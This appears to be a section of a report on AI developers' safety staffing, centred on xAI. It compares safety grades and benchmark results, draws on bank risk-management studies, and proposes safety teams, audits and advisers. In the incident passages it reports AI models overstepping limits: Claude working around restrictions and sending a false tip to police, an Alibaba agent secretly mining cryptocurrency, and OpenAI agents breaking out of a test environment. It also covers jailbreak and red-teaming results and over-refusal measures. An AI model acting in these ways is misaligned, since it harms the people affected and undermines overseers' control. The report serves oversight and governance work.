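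The comparison is also partly circular. The grading sheets describe some companies' safety teams, and reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly better grades for their safety frameworks because the companies had such teams. Companies also get credit for publishing safety research, which requires researchers. Staffing and scores would therefore be somewhat correlated even if safety staff achieved nothing.

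Only the current harms domain is mainly about results, though the institute also included practices such as watermarking and privacy rules. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta in this domain, and xAI failed.

The effects of a small team probably show most directly in risk assessment, where xAI got a D-, because people have to design and run each test. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. Still, a missing test is not itself a harm, and the institute concedes that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice.

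xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh looks like better evidence than it is. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had given xAI 1.17, and by July the score had dropped by almost half. xAI seems to have lost most of its few safety staff in between. However, the grades that fell furthest were those for information sharing, from C to D, and for governance, from D to F. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December, before the image scandal.

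xAI had answered the institute's survey for the December edition but not for July's, and answering it is one of the indicators for information sharing. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, from 1.02 to 0.47, with no known change in its staff. xAI's fourth place had never been secure either, because only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh in December. The institute had also added two indicators, one of them on major incidents, and changed some of the reviewers.

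### How the models behave in tests

Testing the models themselves avoids most of the circularity, because having a safety team doesn't in itself raise a model's benchmark score. The Future of Life Institute collected results from several outside benchmarks in May 2026, but they don't include Meta's model.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | MASK (lower is better) |
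|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | Not available | 38.5 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 32.6 |
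| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 58.6 |

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests that cover areas such as resistance to jailbreaks, social bias, and whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that break common laws or company rules, and a model's score is the share it refuses. In Agent Red Teaming, attackers try to make an AI agent leak secrets or disobey its instructions. MASK is the dishonesty test that xAI uses in its safety framework.

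Claude and GPT-5.5 did well on nearly everything, as we would expect if more safety staff led to better results. Grok and Gemini tied on both broad tests, although Google DeepMind has perhaps ten times as many safety researchers as xAI had in 2025. Z.ai, which reported only product safety staff, did best on AIR-Bench and second best on MASK.

Some of Gemini's numbers are suspect. It scored zero on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, where blind guessing would get about a third of the answers right. The scoring software probably couldn't read Gemini's answers, and the average in the table leaves that test out. On the other four HELM tests, Grok averaged 0.94 and Gemini 0.87. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's overall score is lower than all four category scores it is based on, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

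Grok's weakest HELM test was BBQ, which measures social bias. It scored 0.63, while Claude and GPT-5.5 scored above 0.95. Devin Kim says he was studying racial bias in Grok in the months before xAI fired him, so a safety employee there had at least noticed the problem.

Grok's score on Agent Red Teaming, about twice as bad as Claude's or GPT-5.5's, is the best evidence here that xAI's thin staffing mattered. Defending an agent takes continual work because attackers keep finding new tricks, and a team of three would struggle to keep up. But DeepSeek and Mistral did equally badly, and nobody outside those companies knows how many safety staff they have.

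Grok did surprisingly well on a test of whether models refuse hazardous expert questions in virology. It scored 43.9, where lower is better, close to Claude's 42.3. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 and Gemini 99.5. The Center for AI Safety runs a dashboard that includes this test, Agent Red Teaming and MASK. Dan Hendrycks, who co-authored the dashboard, was apparently still advising xAI at the time. Favoritism is unlikely with published tests like these, but xAI had every reason to know which ones his center cared about, and it may have trained its model with them in mind.

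In a newer test, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Under identical conditions, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300.

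An attacker who can afford a new phone could therefore have defeated either model's safeguards. The two models whose safeguards held came from developers with many safety staff, but so did Gemini. If the number of safety researchers were decisive, Gemini should have done much better than Grok. How a company uses its staff may matter more, as may its willingness to spend money on monitoring and to inconvenience honest users.

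*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of requests about biological research, gives an even clearer result in xAI's favor. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses, which rewards a model for refusing nearly everything. *RefusalBench* also used Youden's J, which is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.6, while one that refuses everything scores zero.

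Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on Youden's J, so it was better at telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology, although it refused only about half as often. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused most often but scored close to zero. But Youden's J gives equal weight to refusing a student's harmless question and helping someone make a weapon, which most people would consider far worse. A model that rarely refuses can therefore score well and still answer more dangerous requests than one that refuses more often.

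On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index based on the same balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common tricks are used. The company keeps a live leaderboard that assessors can use to check new versions of Grok.

All these comparisons have a timing problem. The best count of xAI's safety staff is from mid-2025, but the models tested came out in 2026, after departures and an unknown amount of hiring. Comparing xAI's models over time doesn't settle whether thin staffing leads to worse results either. Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK in August 2025, and Grok 4.3 had a rate of 48.3% in May 2026. The difference is small and could have many causes, and the two figures come from different testers.

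### Serious incidents at well-staffed developers

Anthropic has the highest score in the index, but in October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* says that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

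In one of these cases, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had several safety teams at the time, so having many safety staff doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice a problem quickly.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of press reports, 12 OpenAI employees flagged a user's conversations with ChatGPT as pointing to an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company allegedly refused and only banned the account, and the user opened a second one without being caught. In 2026, eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Sam Altman later apologized, and OpenAI loosened its rules on when to contact the police.

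Twelve people is three or four times the size of xAI's whole safety team in 2025. If the reports are accurate, giving OpenAI's existing staff more authority might have helped, but adding staff would not have.

Well-staffed developers also face many lawsuits over harm to users. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides. The companies dispute much of this, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that a product caused a death.

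Counting such cases would be a poor way to compare developers. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so it would have more incidents even if the two were equally safe. A fair comparison would need incidents per million users, and companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate that rate.

### Whether more staff means more reported incidents

A developer with more safety staff may also report more incidents because it finds more of those that occur. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, discovers 60% of them and publishes half of what it discovers. Outsiders hear of 30. Another developer has 300 incidents but discovers 5% and publishes a fifth of those, so outsiders hear of three. The second developer looks ten times safer despite having three times as many incidents.

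Hospitals have had the same problem. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, expected better-run nursing units to make fewer medication errors. She found that they had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report mistakes.

Something like this probably happens in AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The public knows about it mainly because Anthropic investigated and published a report. If the spies had used Grok instead, xAI's tiny team might well have missed it.

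However, people don't have to be safety researchers to find a problem. During a training run at Alibaba, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. An ordinary firewall detected this when the research team hadn't noticed. Alibaba's researchers then described the episode in a paper.

Incidents that outsiders could hardly miss are worth examining separately, because finding them doesn't depend on how hard a company searches. Grok's image scandal is the worst recent example at xAI. But the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google also came from outsiders, so the better-staffed developers don't look good on this measure either. For incidents inside a company, the time it took to find and stop the problem is a better measure.

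### What happened at banks with stronger risk officers

Banking offers much better data, because there are more banks, they have to publish a lot about themselves, and their failures show up quickly in the share price. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking groups to see whether those with strong, independent risk management suffered smaller extreme losses. These groups held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. The final version of the paper appeared under the same title in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013.

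They didn't count risk staff. They built an index, mostly from the banks' public filings for 1994 to 2009, out of six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, or someone in an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay, without stock and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
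- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these facts into one number, based on how the facts tended to vary together. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves which fact mattered most.

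Their main outcome was tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in each year, or about 12 or 13 days. The average loss on those days was 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after adjusting for size, profits and other differences. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk. For an average bank, that would reduce the loss on a typical bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Their simplest comparison, which did not adjust for lasting differences between banks, gave a reduction of only 5.4%.

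Banks with strong risk management in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in an index of risk management strength. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact sizes of the crisis effects.

The detail most relevant to xAI is that all the banks in the study had a chief risk officer by 2008, yet they fared very differently in the crisis. In 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. The title alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the officer's pay and rank may.

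### Cause and correlation

Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers without real powers to satisfy regulators, while traders and executives keep control. Their results are evidence against this as a general rule. But an average over 72 banks can't rule out the similar suspicion that a particular AI developer's safety adviser is an adviser in name only.

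Another possibility is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years and didn't improve it any faster. A bank's attitude to risk seems to have been hard to change, even after large losses.

Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a culture that stays the same, but it can't rule out that a bank decided to take fewer risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried two more statistical methods and concluded that such changes probably couldn't explain the whole result, though they admitted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

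Causation could also run the other way, since a company that takes bigger risks has more reason to hire people to manage them. Banks with stronger risk management were larger, traded more derivatives and had a larger share of bad loans. This may be why the unadjusted correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant. The same could happen in AI, where the developers with the most capable models have the most to fear from misuse and so probably hire more safety staff. A simple comparison would then understate how useful safety staff are.

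Several of the study's other results were weak. Banks with stronger risk management seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but the effect was no longer significant after a fuller adjustment for size. Risk management had no significant link with derivatives trading during the crisis, or with share returns outside the crisis years. Donald Pagach and Richard Warr's results in *The Effects of Enterprise Risk Management on Firm Performance* (2010) were even less encouraging. Among 106 companies that had announced the hiring of a chief risk officer, they found little effect on most measures of later performance, apart from somewhat steadier earnings.

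The bank study applies only partly to AI. It supports giving the head of safety a senior rank, good pay and a board committee that understands the subject, but it offers little evidence on whether a developer needs three safety researchers or 30. Risk managers at banks also had decades of data on bad loans, while nobody has data on how often an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. A developer could be badly unprepared for such an event and still have excellent results every year until it happened.

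The study does suggest a better way to compare AI developers than counting staff. An assessor could record whether each developer has a head of safety, whether that person is an executive, and how often the board's safety committee meets. Pay will be easier to check because Anthropic and SpaceX both listed their shares in 2026, and American listed companies have to publish what their top executives earn. SpaceX's disclosures, though, may well cover only the people who run its rocket business.

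## Setting up a safety function where there is none

A developer with no safety team should put someone in charge of safety before it hires other safety staff. That person can list the work, recruit people to do it and bring in outsiders to check the results. Nobody appears to have compared ways of setting up a safety function at AI companies, so the case for each step rests on expert opinion, the experience of other industries and some arithmetic.

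### The first steps

The chief executive should assign responsibility for safety to one executive in writing and tell the whole company who it is. That executive shouldn't also run research or products, as Jimmy Ba did at xAI. Some companies use a committee instead. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of 90% for a risk committee of two managers in charge of responsible AI, one in charge of technology risk, and the company's top lawyer. A company with 300 technical staff may not have four such people. Each committee member can also assume that another is dealing with a problem.

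The executive should start by listing what must happen before a model is released and before the company's own staff begin to use it. Each item needs a name, a deadline, the version of the model to test, and the result that would delay the launch. The executive can copy from other companies' frameworks. Of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined, ten scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, while xAI's and Cohere's each scored 10%.

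A company with such a list is less likely to hire for the wrong work. Filling xAI's post of *Manager, Safety Operations*, for example, would not have given the company an evaluator. The undated job advertisement mentions "minimizing existential risks", but the duties were mostly to lead a team that enforced the terms of service and labeled data, and experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses was only a preferred skill.

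The first specialist to hire is an experienced evaluator, because nobody knows which safeguards the model needs until someone has measured what it can do. The next is an engineer to build the safeguards, followed by someone to run incident response. Recruiting those two may take months, and the evaluator can commission outside tests in the meantime.

The executive should have stop authority from the day of the appointment. Under a simple rule, no large training run, internal use of a new model or release would go ahead without the executive's signature. Only the board could overrule a refusal, in writing and within a week. The company should avoid a clause like the one Stelling and colleagues quote from OpenAI's framework on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), under which the leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". OpenAI presumably wanted to keep the group from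 blocking decisions by delay, but the one-week deadline would also prevent that.

### Outside testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of outside audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors use several versions of a model, with and without its safety classifiers, run their own dangerous-capability tests and interview key staff. At the next level, which takes months, they also repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check that staff ran them as described, and read records such as release checklists. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the next one for those closest to the state of the art. The two highest levels, which are meant to detect deliberate deception, weren't feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

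A new safety function should start with the lowest level of audit, because a small team can buy it before it has tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead people about the company, which may use a riskier version internally or loosen a filter the following week. The contract should therefore specify which versions the auditors test and which changes would make their findings out of date.

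It should also let the testers publish their findings without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. All 12 companies scored zero on this point in the study by Stelling and colleagues. xAI had also weakened its commitment to outside testing. Its February 2025 draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version said only that it might show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

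### Internal audit

Someone also has to check whether the company follows its own list. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. This team would be the third line in the "three lines of defense" model that banks use. It would help because directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The head of audit would tell directors how far to trust the head of safety's report to them on how large the risks are.

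Internal auditors could find tests that nobody ran, or sit in on discussions of a bad result and challenge a convenient explanation. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. If Devin Kim's account is right, an internal audit team would have given him someone to turn to besides Elon Musk and an outside adviser.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may also be more likely to have auditors, which could explain the association. Schuett found no frontier developer that appeared to have an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence from AI. Schuett also concedes that auditors slow things down, that executives find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

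Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare ways to set one up. They favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Governance audits are the cheapest, since auditors mainly read documents and interview people, and the findings stay current longest. But these audits can miss what happens in practice. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it failed to fix known security flaws that attackers then used.

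A company can also hire a firm to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sketch three versions. In the smallest, an accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts, and the company doesn't have to delay anything, whatever the result. Even that could have caught xAI's breach of its own limit with Grok Code Fast 1, but it wouldn't have stopped the release. The middle version is worth paying for. Reviewers come every 12 months and interview staff, and the company puts off certain actions until it complies in a few key areas.

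### What experts agreed on in 2023

The broadest expert support for these steps comes from a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. In April and May 2023, they sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that leading AI companies should perhaps follow. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at such companies. Respondents could skip some questions.

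| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | People asked who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 51 |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 98.0% | 51 |
| Have a "significant fraction" of employees work on safety | 96.1% | 51 |
| Have an emergency plan and practice it | 96.1% | 51 |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 92.2% | 51 |
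| Commission outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| Have an internal audit team | 86.3% | 51 |
| Require two people for critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Have a board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |

Only one person disagreed about the chief risk officer. Most of the others who didn't agree were neutral or answered that they didn't know.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The average practice on the list got 85.2% agreement, so internal audit was about as popular as the rest. The statements were also vague. An expert who thinks 5% of employees should work on safety and one who thinks 50% should could both agree to a "significant fraction". The Unjournal commissioned two public evaluations of the paper. The evaluators were generally positive, but they thought the paper might overstate the consensus, and they suspected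 selection bias because some of the statements came from the companies' existing practices.

The survey is also more than three years old and predates xAI's public launch. The newer papers on auditing describe in much more detail how to carry out some of these practices, but they don't show how many experts would still agree.

### How many people a developer needs

None of these papers says how many safety staff a developer should have. The estimate below is for a company with 300 technical staff and uses assumptions that an assessor can replace:

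- The company releases three major models and six smaller updates a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days, which is 3.3 a year.
- One person works 44 weeks a year and 35 hours a week.
- Evaluators cover three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and misbehavior such as deception. In each area, a major model takes eight person-weeks, an update takes two, and writing new tests takes 12 a year. One more engineer keeps the test software running.
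- Three engineers build and repair safeguards. Classifiers also flag 200 conversations a week that someone has to read, at 15 minutes each.
- There are 12 incidents a year, which take three person-weeks each. Drills and planning take another eight.
- Release review takes four person-weeks for a major model and one for an update. System cards, the framework and legal reports take 20 a year.
- The executive works on safety full-time.

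The estimate leaves out alignment research, protection of the model's weights and ordinary content moderation.

| Work | Calculation | Person-weeks a year | Posts, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 72 + 36 + 36 + 44 | 188 | 5 |
| Safeguards | 132 + 74 | 206 | 5 |
| Incident response | 36 + 8 | 44 | 1 |
| Release review | 12 + 6 + 20 | 38 | 1 |
| Executive | 44 | 44 | 1 |
| Total | | 520 | 13 |

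Thirteen people are 4.3% of the technical staff. The numbers are rough, and the company would need about six people if the work took half as long, or about 24 if it took twice as long.

Two people have 88 working weeks a year between them. They could test the three major models (72 weeks) and review those releases (12 weeks). That leaves four weeks for everything else, so nobody would test the updates, write new tests, build classifiers or read flagged conversations. A third person would have time only for incident response.

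Building safeguards would take up all of a three-person team's time. xAI's team in 2025 was roughly in this position. Three people also can't easily provide expertise in biology, hacking and deception, and each would be on call 17 weeks a year.

A company that can afford only three people should therefore use them mainly for oversight. The minimum is an executive with stop authority, an evaluator who chooses the tests and hires outside testers, and an engineer who runs incident response and checks the safeguards. Named product engineers would have to build the safeguards and read the flagged conversations. This would still count as a small safety function if the product engineers had enough time for that work.

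### What AI agents can take over

AI agents can now do much of the labor in this estimate, including writing test software, running and grading thousands of questions, trying out jailbreaks and sorting flagged conversations. If they halve the work on evaluations and on building safeguards, and cut the time spent reading flagged conversations by three quarters, the total falls from 520 person-weeks to about 305, and the company needs eight posts instead of 13. If the agents also let the company release twice as many models, about a third of that saving disappears.

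People still have to decide which harms to test for, judge whether a bad score means real danger, and check the agents. Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an "infinite regress". One practical answer is for a person to grade a random sample of, say, 100 answers from every important test before signing off. The model under test shouldn't be its own only grader, because it may have the same blind spots when grading as when answering, or deliberately go easy on itself. The agents also need a secure place to work, as OpenAI learned when some of its agents broke out of a test environment.

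The company needs a person who can refuse to approve a launch, defend the refusal to the board and lose their job for getting the decision wrong. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility, though it can recommend a delay, and its recommendation may be better than a tired evaluator's.

### Terms for an outside adviser

An adviser can give the executive and the board a second opinion. To be useful in this design, the adviser would need a contract with terms like these:

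1. The adviser works at least 16 hours a month, plus three full days before each major release. With three major releases, that is 264 hours a year.
2. The adviser receives the raw test results when the executive does, including transcripts and failed runs, and can use the unreleased model with and without its safeguards.
3. The company replies to written advice in writing within ten working days, and before the launch if the advice concerns one. The reply names the person who decided.
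4. The adviser meets the independent directors twice a year without executives present and can write to them at any time. They receive a copy whenever the company rejects advice.
5. The adviser may resign at any time and publicly explain why, including that the company rejected a warning. Only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker stay confidential.
6. The adviser publishes all financial ties to AI companies and waits a year before taking a job at the developer or a competitor.

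The last term adapts the disclosure and waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. The written reply is probably the most useful term for the effort involved, because it takes an hour and makes the advice hard for the company to forget. Company lawyers may resist it because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, records showing that a company knew about a danger and did nothing can help prove negligence in court. That risk also gives executives a good reason to take the advice seriously.

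The executive, not the adviser, has stop authority under these terms. An adviser who thinks the executive is wrong can go to the board.

### Cost, speed and small size

If safety staff earn the same as other technical staff, 13 new posts add 4.3% to the technical payroll. Outside tests and computing power cost extra. Homewood and colleagues concede that some costs of an outside review are no lower for a smaller company, so a small developer may find it too expensive. They suggest a narrower review, one employee to deal with the reviewers, and an internal check beforehand to fix obvious problems. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford all this, though it may struggle to find people to hire.

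The objection that an internal audit would slow developers down is more serious. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparations before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months. He replies that haste is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That isn't a very good example, because a safety auditor wouldn't normally check a demonstration for factual errors.

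Audits don't have to delay releases. Even a quick one takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, or about half the time between major models, but auditors can examine past releases once a year. Then only the tests and the release review have to be completed before a finished model launches. In the example above, one evaluator needs eight weeks per area, so testing has to begin on early versions about two months ahead, with a shorter check of the final one.

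Small companies can also start by hiring outside firms to do work they can't yet do themselves. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit work in 2018, later shared it with an outside firm, and did most of it in-house by 2024. A laboratory with 30 people could do the same with audits and evaluations. Its size shouldn't exempt it if its model is as capable as a large company's, because the model could do as much harm.

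### How such a function fails

A safety function can formally exist for years without affecting any release. Most failures leave evidence that an assessor can ask to see.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't fill the posts | The same job is still open after six months, or the head of safety is still "interim" after a year |
| Staff finish the tests too late | The test reports have later dates than the launch |
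| Staff test the wrong version | The version in the report isn't the one customers use |
| Product work takes over | Evaluators' names appear on product launches, and nobody has written a new test in a year |
| Stop authority exists only on paper | Every bad result led to an exception, with no written reason |
| Executives control the auditors | The chief executive edits their reports or sets their pay |
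| Employees keep quiet | The anonymous channel receives nothing, and interviewees all give the same answer |
| Outside testers go easy on the company | The testing firm also sells it consulting, or replaced a stricter firm |
| AI agents check themselves | No record shows that a person graded a sample |
| The adviser loses access | The adviser sees the results later before each launch |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. An anonymous channel may be empty because nothing is wrong. It may also be empty because people fear retaliation or think a report would change nothing, which are two of the reasons for silence that Homewood and colleagues list. Private interviews can help tell which explanation applies.

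A year without a delayed release is just as ambiguous, because the models may have been fine. The executive can test whether bad results get reported by giving an evaluator a fake one a week before a launch, telling only the board, and recording who hears about it and when. If the fake result hasn't reached the executive by the day before the launch, a real one probably wouldn't have either. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills in its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.
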